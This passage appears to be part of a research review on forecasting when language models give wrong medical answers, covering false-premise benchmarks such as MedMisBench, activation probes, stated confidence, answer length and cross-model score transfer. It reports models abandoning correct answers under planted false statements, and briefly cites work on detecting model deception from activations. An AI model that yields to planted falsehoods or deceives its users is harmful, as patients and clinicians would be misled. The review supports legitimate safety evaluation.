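The best evidence on newer models comes from *MedMisBench*, by Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026). For each of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions, they had a language model write a false statement supporting a wrong option. They then tested 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on each question with and without the statement.

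One false statement cut average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models switched to a wrong answer on 51.5% of the questions they had originally answered correctly, usually choosing the option that the statement supported. Some of these switches may have been defensible, because clinicians who reviewed a sample of 89 questions judged that the original answer clearly remained correct in only 84% of them.

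Models that were more accurate on the original questions were not reliably less likely to switch to a wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, had the highest accuracy, at 83.5%, but switched to a wrong answer 65.0% of the time. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning scored 81.3% and switched 36.1% of the time. More reasoning made the GPT and Claude models slightly less likely to switch and the Gemini models more likely to.

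How the prompt presented the falsehood mattered greatly. Models switched 69.5% of the time when it appeared in a guideline, discharge note or similar document, 65.2% when the prompt simply stated it, and 18.5% when it appeared as a patient's belief. They also switched far more often in response to invented exceptions to a rule (64.1%) and false thresholds (60.9%) than to irrelevant but eye-catching details (20.9%).

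Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, had found something similar in models from 2024. They told each model either that other physicians had "ruled out" the correct answer or that those physicians thought it "might not be" the answer. The confident version misled the models more. The evidence that confidence matters is stronger than the evidence for the distress that Ni and colleagues varied, at least when the confident claim is false.

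Some models endorse false claims much less often under other conditions. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (*Why LLMs Give In*, 2026) tested five openly available models on 500 consumer health questions, each paired with one physician-checked false claim. When the first prompt included the claim, the models endorsed it in only 2.5% of answers. Half of these trials also supplied the verified answer, but the rate was still only 3.7% in the trials that did not.

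That is far below the 51.5% in *MedMisBench*, and nobody has tested why. One likely reason is that Ping and colleagues always attributed the claim to the user, while most of the damage in *MedMisBench* came from claims that looked like documents or plain facts. Their questions also came from public health websites and called for written answers, so there was no wrong option to choose. Neither figure is a general error rate for prompts with a false premise.

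Ping and colleagues also found that risk varied more between questions than between models. A question one standard deviation above the average had about 67 times the odds of an average question, while a model one standard deviation above the average had 3.2 times the odds of an average model. This is encouraging for text-only scores, which use the question but not the model. Each question had only one false claim, so the variation might come from the claims rather than the questions, but both are part of the prompt's text.

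A scorer could easily recognize part of the pattern from a question's topic. The models gave in 16.6% of the time on questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other categories. These rates combine claims in the first prompt with later challenges to a correct answer, and the category with the highest rate contained only 45 questions.

### Why a scorer has to know the medicine

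A text-only score works best on prompts with false premises. When a prompt mentions a positive result from a blood test that doesn't exist, the source of the likely error is in the text, so a scorer that detects the invented test can raise the risk score without any information about the model that will answer. The prompt's wording reveals little about whether a model will give the right dose of a rare drug, because that depends on the model's training.

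Noticing the trap in the CRHI question takes medical knowledge. The question is short, grammatical and specific, so most features of wording would mark it as safe. A count of rare words might flag it, but would also flag obscure genuine indices. Lu and colleagues deliberately made traps hard to detect from wording by having physicians check that each one sounded natural and fit the surrounding text, because a model could catch a clumsy one by simple pattern recognition.

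Looking up names in a medical database would reveal an invented drug, but not a false dose limit for a real one. This gap is serious because false thresholds did a lot of damage in *MedMisBench*.

A strong language model can recognize many false premises. When Sambara and colleagues instructed the models to identify false assumptions before answering, GPT-5 corrected at least one in 85% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 in 84%. A scorer built on such a model might do about as well, though nobody has tested this. It may well also miss the same false premises that the model misses when answering, such as an invented index.

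Access to a search engine might help. In a test by Zhou, Zou and colleagues on very difficult questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to a wrong answer 81.5% of the time without search and 16.1% with it. A smaller Gemini model still switched 40.7% of the time with search. The test measured how models answer questions, but a scorer could also use search to check a prompt's claims before any answer exists.

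The false-alarm rate is also unknown. *MedRedFlag* contains only questions with a false premise, so it can't show how often a model would object to a question without one. Suppose a scorer flagged 85% of prompts with a false premise and 10% of those without. If 3.3% of prompts had a false premise, as on the Reddit forum, fewer than one in four flagged prompts would contain one.

Even a scorer that recognized every false premise would miss many errors. Models' average error rates are 28.9% on the original *MedMisBench* questions and 62.0% on the same questions with a false statement added. In a set with equal numbers of each, a scorer that flagged exactly the altered questions would catch 68% of the errors but also flag 35% of the questions that models answered correctly. Its AUROC would be 0.67, because models often get the original questions wrong and sometimes answer the altered ones correctly.

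### Are longer prompts riskier?

Length is the easiest feature of a prompt to measure, and it has a different effect in almost every study.

| Study | Comparison | Result for longer prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Matched mental health questions | More factual errors |
| Omar and colleagues | The same case in a short and a long version | Slightly lower odds of error |
| Mingole and colleagues | Health questions from different people | Best ratings at medium length |
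| Lim and colleagues | Exam questions with and without some of the clinical details | Usually more accurate with the details |
| Watson and colleagues | General questions | Fewer errors overall, but more on open questions without a passage |

The studies disagree partly because they vary different things. Omar and colleagues come closest to testing length, because their two versions contained the same medical information and differed only in the number of words. The effect was small and concerns one kind of error, in which a model accepts an invented detail. A longer text may make such a detail less prominent, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

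Lim and colleagues removed one category of detail at a time, such as the patient's history or laboratory results, from licensing exam questions. Accuracy fell most when they removed physical examination findings or test results, and least when they removed the patient's age, sex and other demographic details. On a harder set of questions, the patient's history mattered most. However, one Gemini model did better on treatment questions without the demographic details.

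In the other two clinical studies, the long and short prompts were different questions, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of difficulty. Mingole and colleagues found that answers to prompts of 50 to 60 characters had a median validity rating of 2 out of 5. The median was 4 for prompts of 60 to 250 characters and 3 for longer ones. The researchers suggest that very short prompts may leave out something essential. But people who write 1,000 characters about their health probably have more complicated problems than people who write 100, and would be harder to advise however long their prompts were.

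The way the prompts were collected could also have affected the result. The 34 participants were in a competition with a $1,000 prize for the most harmful answers, so some may have written elaborate prompts to cause failures. About two thirds of the answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times.

Ni and colleagues' finding conflicts with this less than it seems. If their word counts cover the whole prompt, 17 and 22 words are roughly 100 and 130 characters. Both are well inside the range where Mingole and colleagues found the best answers, so Ni and colleagues' "long" prompts would be medium-length in Mingole and colleagues' study. The failed prompts that GPT-4o labeled short and vague don't contradict the matched pairs either. Longer prompts led to more errors on average, but among prompts of similar length, vaguer ones seemed to do worse.

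A score trained to treat length as a warning sign, based on the mental health questions, would be slightly misleading on the cases with invented details, where longer prompts carried slightly less risk. Anyone using length in a score therefore has to check its effect on the kind of prompt the score will be used for. It may be better to measure what length stands in for, such as whether a prompt includes the relevant test results. This is harder to determine than word count, but missing test results are more clearly connected with wrong answers.

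## What is gained by looking inside the model or at its answer?

A model's activations often predict its errors better than the question's text, especially on kinds of question not in the training data. On medical questions, the gain is substantial for some models and close to zero for others. The finished answer contains further information about whether it is right. Generating it also costs very little compared with an expert's time, so a clinic that can run the model rarely has a good reason to predict errors without the answer.

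### A probe built from two averages

The idea of predicting from a model's internals whether it will know an answer dates from at least 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues called the predicted probability P(IK), short for "I know". Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues consider that work one of the closest forerunners of their own probe. Kadavath and colleagues' work covered older proprietary models and came without code, so other researchers could not simply reuse the method.

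The newer probe needs only two averages. If h is a question's activations, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of h for questions the model got right and wrong, then:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

score(h) = (h − (μ₊ + μ₋)/2) · w / ‖w‖

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the products, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score is the question's distance from the midpoint between the two averages, measured along the line that joins them. Low scores indicate high risk. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If μ₊ is (3, 1) and μ₋ is (1, 1), a question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The second entry has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

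Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on five other question sets. They compared the probe with an assessor that used text embeddings from OpenAI, and with each model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%, that it would answer correctly. The table shows the average AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Assessor | Stated confidence | Probe |
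|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The assessor did slightly better than the probe on trivia for five of the six models. On the next four sets, the probe beat the better of the two baselines in 22 of 24 comparisons. The paper's text gives the probe's lead as 4 to 39 points, but the results table shows a range from 8 points behind to 35 points ahead. Embedding assessors also failed on unfamiliar benchmarks in tests by Zhou and colleagues, so the probe's advantage is on unfamiliar material, which is what a hospital would face.

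No method predicted well on GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. Clinical prompts that ask a model to combine several findings may resemble these problems more than they resemble trivia questions, though nobody has checked this with the same probe.

The labels are also slightly wrong for clinical use, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and in a clinic, declining to answer is not a factual error. Some models gave this reply to some questions, and those questions had the lowest scores, so part of the probe's success comes from predicting when a model will decline to answer.

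### Before, during and after a worked solution

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, had more success with maths problems. They trained a small neural network on a model's activations to predict whether its step-by-step solution would be right. They compared it with a similar network that used features from BERT, a small 2018 language model that had access only to the text. Half of the solutions were wrong, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

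| Answering model and problems | BERT, before the solution | Activations, before the solution | Activations, after the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, algebra | 53.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese school | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B, algebra | 60.1% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral 7B, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
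| Mistral 7B, Chinese school | 65.5% | 67.1% | 71.4% |

Before the solution was written, predictions from activations were 1.6 to 7.3 points more accurate than BERT's predictions from the text. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. BERT is also weak by current standards, and a stronger text model might do as well as the activations.

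The finished solution helped a lot on the algebra problems and much less elsewhere. For Mistral's algebra solutions, most of the gain came in the last tenth of the text, where accuracy rose from 67.4% to 80.2%. BERT improved on these solutions too, to 71.8%. Mistral's wrong solutions often ended with a remark that the answer options must be mistaken, which even a shallow classifier can detect.

Another option is to stop the model partway through its reasoning and predict whether its answer will be wrong. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a predictor using the model's activations 48 word-pieces into the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.758 on answers that had not yet stated a conclusion, compared with 0.641 for a word-frequency classifier using the same text. Only 45 of these 412 answers were wrong, and the activations did not beat every method that used the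 visible text.

A probe may partly be detecting simple features of the prompt, such as its length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) notes that prompt length alone predicts above chance whether a model's code will pass its tests, and removes the part of the activations that length explains. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares its probes with word counts and word frequencies. A clinical probe needs the same checks because the relation between length and error varies widely across kinds of prompts.

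### Does a model have special access to its own errors?

A model's activations might reflect how hard a question is for any model, or whether this model has stored the relevant fact. Only the second requires looking inside the model that will answer. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by predicting a model's correctness from its own activations and from those of other models given the same question.

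On the full test sets, a model's own activations had little or no advantage over another model's in predicting its errors. For factual questions, this was because the three models agreed about 80% of the time on which ones they got right or wrong. On only the questions where the models differed, a model's own activations were about 5% better for factual questions and no better for maths.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from fine-tuning. Llama 3 70B predicted its own success on exam questions with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. Llama gets about 78% of these questions right, so always predicting success would do about as well.

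The wording of some prompts, such as a request for the dose of a rare drug, reveals little about whether the model can answer correctly. Activations seem to add some information for these prompts, but most of what probes detect is probably general difficulty, which a good reader could also judge from the question.

### Probes on medical questions

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested probes on about 21,000 medical questions for each of four models. Three were built for medicine, and the fourth was Llama 3.1 8B. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 at the end of the prompt, before any answer.

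Those figures pool four question sets with very different error rates. Meditron, one of the medical models, got 74% of the US licensing questions in MedQA wrong, but only 5% of a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. A probe can therefore score well by recognizing which set a question came from. The third column below shows the AUROC, calculated from the published counts, when each question's risk score is simply its set's error rate.

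| Answering model | Probe, all four sets | Set's error rate only | Probe trained and tested on MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

For Llama, the probe clearly detects more than the source of the question. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, it is barely better than knowing the source, and within MedQA it is not far above chance. The paper describes its main measuring point both as the end of the prompt and as the first word-piece of the answer, so the MedQA results may come from the answer rather than the prompt.

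A threshold that catches 90% of Llama's errors would flag about 45% of the questions. Of the flagged answers, 41% would be wrong, compared with just under 4% of the unflagged ones. That seems close to usable on these questions, but a clinic's prompts are unlikely to include so many easy cases. Almost a quarter of the questions come from the generated set, where Llama's error rate is under 2%.

The Llama probe trained on MedQA reached an AUROC of 0.82 on Indian medical entrance questions, but only 0.61 on expert-labeled questions about research findings. Vankadaru and colleagues also altered the neurons that best indicated errors, but this did not reliably reduce errors.

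Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, improved the probe by inserting a few trained vectors into the model's input, which changes the activations in ways that make errors easier to detect. When the probe was applied after the model answered MedQA questions, the added vectors raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.74 to 0.84 for Qwen3 32B. For the smallest version, Qwen3 0.6B, the probe performed close to chance with or without them.

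In eight of nine comparisons across medical, trivia and maths questions, the improved probe did better before the model answered than an ordinary probe did afterwards. A better method can therefore matter more than having the answer. But the improved probe still needs medical training data. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained both kinds of probe on trivia and maths and tested them on MedQA, using Gemma 3 12B, scores fell to about 0.5.

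### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence needs no training or access to activations, so it works with any commercial model. But when a model states its confidence before answering, it has mostly been a poor guide to whether the answer will be right. In tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence was no better than guessing on four of six datasets. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did better, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.69 on the factual datasets and 0.91 on simple arithmetic, where it beat the probe. Current models are much stronger, and these results don't show how well their stated confidence would predict errors.

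Confidence in a finished answer is more informative. On general exam questions, Xiao and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.81 for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.74 for those from Gemma 3 27B. Stated confidence differed from the actual success rate by 16 percentage points on average. A model fine-tuned on graded answers did better, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 and an average gap below 4 points.

Results on medical images are more worrying. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six models about chest X-rays and had them state their confidence. Qwen2-VL gave its confidence as 100% in 89% of its responses, and 74% of those responses contained an error. GPT-5.1's stated confidence was off by 41 points on average and Gemini 3 Flash's by 11. A clinic shouldn't rely on such figures without first using graded answers to correct them.

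### What the answer adds

Nothing about the question "In which country were the 1948 Winter Olympics held?" suggests that a model will get it wrong. Once the model answers "Norway", anyone who knows that the Games were in Switzerland can see the mistake. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example for a detector that works only from the question and answer. A language model chooses criteria such as factual grounding, weights them, and scores the answer from 1 to 10.

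Xiao and colleagues measured how much seeing the answer improves predictions on general exam questions. They compared predictors given only the question, the question and the chosen option, or the question and the full response. Each addition improved the predictions, and the wording of the response mattered as well as the option chosen.

Simple confidence measures taken from an answer can still do worse than a probe. Vankadaru and colleagues tested one such measure, the probability each model gave to the words in its own answer. For Llama, its AUROC was 0.76, below the 0.84 from the probe run before the answer. For PMC-LLaMA it was 0.27, which means the model tended to give higher probabilities to its wrong answers than to its correct ones.

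Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times and treating disagreement among its answers as a warning. It can catch guesses, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, compared this method with a probe on MedQA questions. They gave four small models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The probe's AUROC was 6 to 11 points higher than that of repeated sampling. However, they compared only three samples with the model's default reply, so the agreement score could take just four values, and more samples might have narrowed the gap.

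For the two larger models, the probability that the model gave to "yes" did as well as the probe. This method requires no training, but it needs access to the model's output probabilities. Exam writers wrote the proposed wrong answers, so the test doesn't show how well any of these methods detect a model's own mistakes.

The probe also still did worse on questions from unfamiliar sources when an answer was included. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 on one new set of medical questions and by 0.21 on another. Rewriting the harder set in MedQA's format made no difference. On 84 questions written by real patients, the AUROC was about 0.7 for the two larger models, but 0.61 and 0.54 for the smaller ones. The probe's raw probabilities were off by 34 points on average, and by 13.5 points after a standard correction.

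Kapadia and Masum (2026), in *Agentic Hallucination Risk Scoring for Medical LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, built a system that computes five measures of uncertainty from a medical answer and escalates doubtful cases to a GPT model, which supplies clinical knowledge for a revision. They report a safety increase of up to 38% at the most sensitive setting. They also found that entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible words, best separated the escalated answers from the rest. But the system uses uncertainty to decide what to escalate, so this is not evidence that entropy identifies wrong answers.

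### Answer length in chest X-ray reading

Answer length is among the simplest things to measure, and in Wang and Li's study it seems to predict errors very well. A regression using only length reached an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's stated confidence, the type of request and the complexity of the case raised this only to 0.858. Over all 15,408 responses, the raw character count gave 0.782. A regression on length alone ranks responses in nearly the same order as the raw count, so the 0.843 presumably comes from a subset.

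Much of this signal was available before the models answered, because error rates differed among the three types of request. Averaged over the six models, the error rate was 87% when Wang and Li asked for a description of every finding, 33% when they asked whether one particular finding was present, and 95% when they asked for a differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible explanations. Based on the published rates, ranking the responses by type of request alone gives an AUROC of about 0.84, which matches the best result for length over all the models together. Length did better for some individual models, with an AUROC of up to 0.908 for InternVL2, but the type of request alone gives about 0.90 for that model.

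Within each type, length was much less useful. Its AUROC was 0.789 for differential diagnoses, 0.645 for full descriptions and 0.449 for questions about one finding, which is slightly worse than guessing. Longer responses contain more statements, so they have more chances to include at least one error even if each statement is equally reliable. The error count also includes omissions, so this is not purely a test of predicting false statements.

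Anyone who evaluates an answer-based score should therefore check how much of its performance comes from the request. A hospital that knows its staff get worse results from open-ended requests can act on that without measuring any responses.

### Why not just run the model?

Suppose an answer costs one cent to generate, and a physician paid $120 an hour needs two minutes to check it. Generating 100 answers costs $1, and checking them costs $400. Scoring prompts without generating answers saves at most $1, while choosing the right answers to check can save hundreds of dollars. The answers are therefore worth generating if they make the score even slightly better at choosing which ones to check. A probe saves less than $1 because the model still has to process the prompt.

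The case for predicting errors in advance is stronger when they are rare. If a prompt leads to an error 1% of the time, a clinic would need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing an error, and someone would have to check them all. Ten graded answers, the number Miftakhova and Zaytsev used, would include an error only about 10% of the time.

He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, make a similar argument about rare behaviors such as deception. They trained networks that use a model's activations on a prompt to forecast its average activations while it writes an answer. Detectors applied to one type of forecast predicted the behaviors better than detectors applied to the prompt's activations, though some gains were small. He and Jiralerspong did not test factual errors.

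Sometimes the model can't be run yet or is expensive to run. A hospital may want to compare draft prompts before it has chosen a model or has permission to send patient data to one. A task that takes an AI agent hours costs far more than one cent. But when a chatbot is answering one patient's question, the system can generate the answer, check it, and hold it back if it looks wrong.

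## Does a score hold for another model?

A text-only score is most attractive to a hospital that hasn't yet chosen a model, but the same prompt can be nearly safe with one model and risky with another. Some prompts are risky with most models, so a score can partly hold for another model, though its rough ranking of prompts holds better than its estimates of how large the risk is.

### The same questions put to several models

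*Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* (Jiang, Sun and Chen, 2026) put 24 questions about a sudden inflammation of the pancreas to five chatbots in April 2026. *Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with 20 questions about gestational hypertension, high blood pressure that begins in pregnancy. In each study, every model answered the same questions once each. The table shows how many answers contained a factual error.

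| Model family | Acute pancreatitis | Gestational hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0 of 24 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini | 1 of 24 | 0 of 20 |
| Grok | 1 of 24 | Not tested |
| Qwen | 5 of 24 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 9 of 24 | 0 of 20 |
| Doubao | Not tested | 1 of 20 |
| Wenxin Yiyan | Not tested | 18 of 20 |

These samples are small, so a difference between zero errors and one could easily be chance. Zero errors in 24 answers is compatible with a true error rate as high as 14%, and nine errors with one from 19% to 59%. The difference between GPT-5.4 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 on pancreatitis is still unlikely to be chance. DeepSeek made errors on nine questions that GPT got right, and the reverse never happened. Two equally accurate models would produce a split that lopsided about four times in 1,000.

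The 18 errors from Wenxin Yiyan are weaker evidence than they look. One obstetrician graded every answer for accuracy on a five-point scale, where 4 meant minor omissions or imprecision and 3 counted as a factual error. Wenxin Yiyan received eighteen 3s and two 4s, while Gemini received twenty 4s, so the 90-percentage-point gap in their error rates depends on one-point differences in one person's judgment. The pancreatitis study had two graders who didn't know which model wrote each answer, but they agreed only moderately on which answers contained errors, and a third doctor settled the disagreements.

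DeepSeek had the most errors on pancreatitis and none on gestational hypertension. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the graders and standards differed and the DeepSeek versions may have too. But a hospital couldn't have predicted either result from the other.

A text-only score gives each pancreatitis question the same number for all five models. Errors appeared in 16 of the 120 answers, so if the score perfectly matched the models' average error rate, its predictions would average 13.3%. That is about a third of the observed rate for DeepSeek and well above those for GPT, Gemini and Grok.

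### Which part of the risk can the text explain?

The risk of a prompt with a particular model can be split into four parts:

risk = overall average + prompt effect + model effect + interaction

The prompt effect is how much riskier a prompt is than others, averaged over models. The model effect is how much more error-prone a model is than others, averaged over prompts. The interaction is what remains after accounting for both, such as a model doing unusually badly on one kind of question. In this invented example, each cell shows the chance of a factual error.

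| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose of a rare drug | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| Side effects of a common drug | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Average | 15% | 25% | 20% |

The best possible text-only scores for these two prompts are 25% and 15%, but they put the prompts in the wrong order for model A. The prompt and model effects each move the risk 5 points up or down from the overall average, and the interaction moves it 15 points up or down. Squaring these numbers gives 25, 25 and 225, so the prompt and the model each account for 9% of the variation in risk, and the interaction accounts for 82%.

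The model effect is easy to add. Someone grades a sample of the other model's answers, estimates that model's overall error rate, and shifts every score up or down to match. This improves calibration but doesn't change how the prompts are ranked. Correcting the ranking requires graded answers from that model on many kinds of prompt.

Real data also suggest that a prompt score shared across models would miss a large part of each model's risk. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, collected answers to 222 patient questions from four chatbots in late 2024. Physicians called 22% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers "problematic", 28% of Gemini's, 32% of GPT-4o's and 43% of Llama's. The label covers missing information and failure to ask about the patient's history, as well as false statements. Correlations between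 pairs of models' results ranged from 0.26 to 0.38.

By these figures, differences between the models' overall rates account for only about 3% of the variation in outcomes. The questions account for 25% to 37%, which is the most a text-only score could explain. The remaining 60% to 72% combines model-question interaction, chance and inconsistent grading, which can't be separated with only one answer from each model per question. The questions' share may be inflated because the same physician graded all four answers to a question, so a strict physician would make that question look risky for every model.

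*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) covers 17 models and 270 programming requests, nearly all of them impossible to fulfill as written, such as requests to use software that doesn't exist. Differences between prompts explained 34% of the variation in whether a model invented something, and differences between models explained 15%. Ping and colleagues likewise found more variation between health questions than between models.

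Chance may account for less of the remainder than interaction does, but the evidence is indirect. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which covers reasoning tasks, differences between repeat runs made up only about 1% of the variation. But that figure measures only whether a whole run went better or worse, and luck on individual questions would be in the quarter of the variation that the analysis left unexplained.

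Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, include the interaction in a formula for the probability p of a correct answer:

log [p / (1 − p)] = θ + β − d

Here θ is the model's overall ability, β is how easy the question is for models in general, and d is the distance between the model and the question on a map fitted to the results. A text-only score can estimate β but not θ or d. Two of the 1,348 models had almost the same accuracy over 5,761 reasoning questions, 64.97% and 64.85%, yet one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. Some of the interaction between model and question came from the multiple-choice format, since certain models did much better when the correct option was labeled A and others when it was C. This would not affect written answers to patients.

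How much the model matters also depends on the task. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, five models were all right or all wrong on 78% of items about an unsuitable dosage form or route, but on only 27% of items where the drug didn't fit the diagnosis. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that every model explained terminology accurately more than 97% of the time. On questions about how certain a diagnosis was, Grok gave fully accurate answers 92% of the time and GPT-4o mini about 62%, although most of GPT-4o mini's weaker answers were ambiguous or incomplete rather than wrong. A text-only score could safely mark the terminology questions as low risk for all these models, but no single score would suit all of them on the questions about certainty.

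### Prompts that trouble many models

The four chatbots in the study by Draelos and colleagues all gave acceptable answers to the same 80 questions and problematic answers to the same nine, including "How do you treat hypothermia?" and "Can you breastfeed with HIV?" If the chatbots had failed independently, those counts would have been about 49 and two.

Wrong answers also overlapped in *Performance of Large Language Models in Metabolic Bariatric Surgery*. For an average pair of models, both were wrong on 52% of the questions that at least one got wrong. If models with similar accuracy made errors independently, the overlap would be about 20%.

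Question difficulty has the clearest evidence of raising risk in more than one model. *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures* uses 316 questions from a German medical exam, with difficulty ratings based on data from users of a study platform. The error rate rose from 1.1% on the easiest questions to 21.9% on the hardest for GPT-5 Instant, and from 1.1% to 18.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A new clinical prompt has no such user data, so a scorer would have to estimate its difficulty from the text. Difficulty also may not predict errors for every model. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), an analysis of 71 models on medical exam questions, found that only some models' results followed question difficulty.

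Wording can also matter across a group of models. In *Refusing the Impossible*, 17 models invented something an average of 64% of the time when a request looked like routine documentation work and 43% when it came from someone learning to program. These averages don't show that the framing affects every model, and nobody has shown that the effect applies to clinical prompts. Watson and colleagues' findings about vague wording come from GPT-4o alone.

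More accurate models may make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they are more accurate overall. The paper's main measure covers only questions that both models missed, so it doesn't show how often two models miss the same question.

Two studies of medical genetics differ on whether models make the same errors. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, five questions were missed by more than one model, and on each of them those models all chose the same wrong option. In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to miss different questions. But they made only eight and nine errors in 233 questions, so a few different answers could change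 that result.

None of these studies trained a score on one model's errors and tested it on another's. The correlations reported by Draelos and colleagues suggest that using GPT-4o's actual grade on each question as the risk score for Claude would give an AUROC of roughly 0.65 to 0.71. A score trained on GPT-4o's errors would be at a further disadvantage because it could only estimate those grades from the question's text. Training on many models' errors might work better, since averaging removes the peculiarities of any one model.

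Shared failures matter most when a clinic plans to send risky prompts to a different model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) treats a share π of prompts as defeating every model, and assumes that models otherwise fail independently with probability α. The chance that all m models fail is then:

π + (1 − π)αᵐ

If π is 3% and α is 20%, four models all fail on about 3.2% of prompts, and adding more models can never bring this below 3%. A clinic should send these prompts to a person, and a text-only score that could find them would be useful whichever model the clinic ran.

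Questions that every model gets wrong may be a small minority. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 3,076 medical exam questions to 12 current and older models. All 12 were right on 47.1% of the questions and all 12 were wrong on 3.5%. On the remaining 49.4%, some models were right and others were wrong, so the risk of an error depended on which model answered.

### How scores age

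A score trained on an old model can go out of date even if the prompts stay the same. Pan and colleagues used 131 health prompts that had produced errors in every baseline answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave these prompts, without any added tricks, to 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. An automatic detector found errors in 62.6% of answers from proprietary models and 72.5% of answers from open ones.

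So these prompts were still risky, but a predicted risk of 100% would have been too high. Part of the drop may come from how the prompts were chosen rather than from better models. They were included because of past failures, and even GPT-4 might have answered some correctly on another try. The detector was also right only 82% of the time in a balanced test. Correcting for its mistakes raises the average error rate from about 67% to about 74%, which matches the study's headline figure.

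"Error" here included unsafe advice and ignored instructions. False or outdated medical facts appeared in 29% of answers from proprietary models and 49% of those from open models. The researchers didn't test ordinary prompts the same way, so their results don't show how much riskier the old problem prompts still were than average.

Error rates have fallen much faster for some kinds of question than for others. On US licensing questions, GPT-4 had an error rate of 13.9% in 2023, and the best models tested by Nananukul and Kejriwal had 5.3%. On questions about the conclusions of research abstracts, GPT-4's rate was 18.8% and the best recent rate was 18.4%. A score calibrated to GPT-4 would now overstate the best models' risk by a factor of 2.6 on the licensing questions but be about right on the research questions, so scaling every score down by the same factor wouldn't fix the problem.

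A hospital may not be using the best model, either. On the licensing questions, the error rate was 8.1% for Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model from 2026, and 32.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, a similar-sized model from 2024. Both are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, which keeps patient data in-house.

Features that predicted errors well in older models may predict them less well in newer ones. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, all four models did worse on Japanese exam questions that students found difficult. But three still got more than 90% of the difficult questions right, so there was less variation for a difficulty score to predict.

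Models can also make fewer errors on published questions because they saw them in training. When Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options, the strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the hidden questions. Across all 12 models, accuracy was 7.4 points higher on questions that a model could reconstruct. Those questions may be easier, but if memorization helped, a score trained on public questions would underestimate the risk of new ones.

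### Search, evidence and instructions

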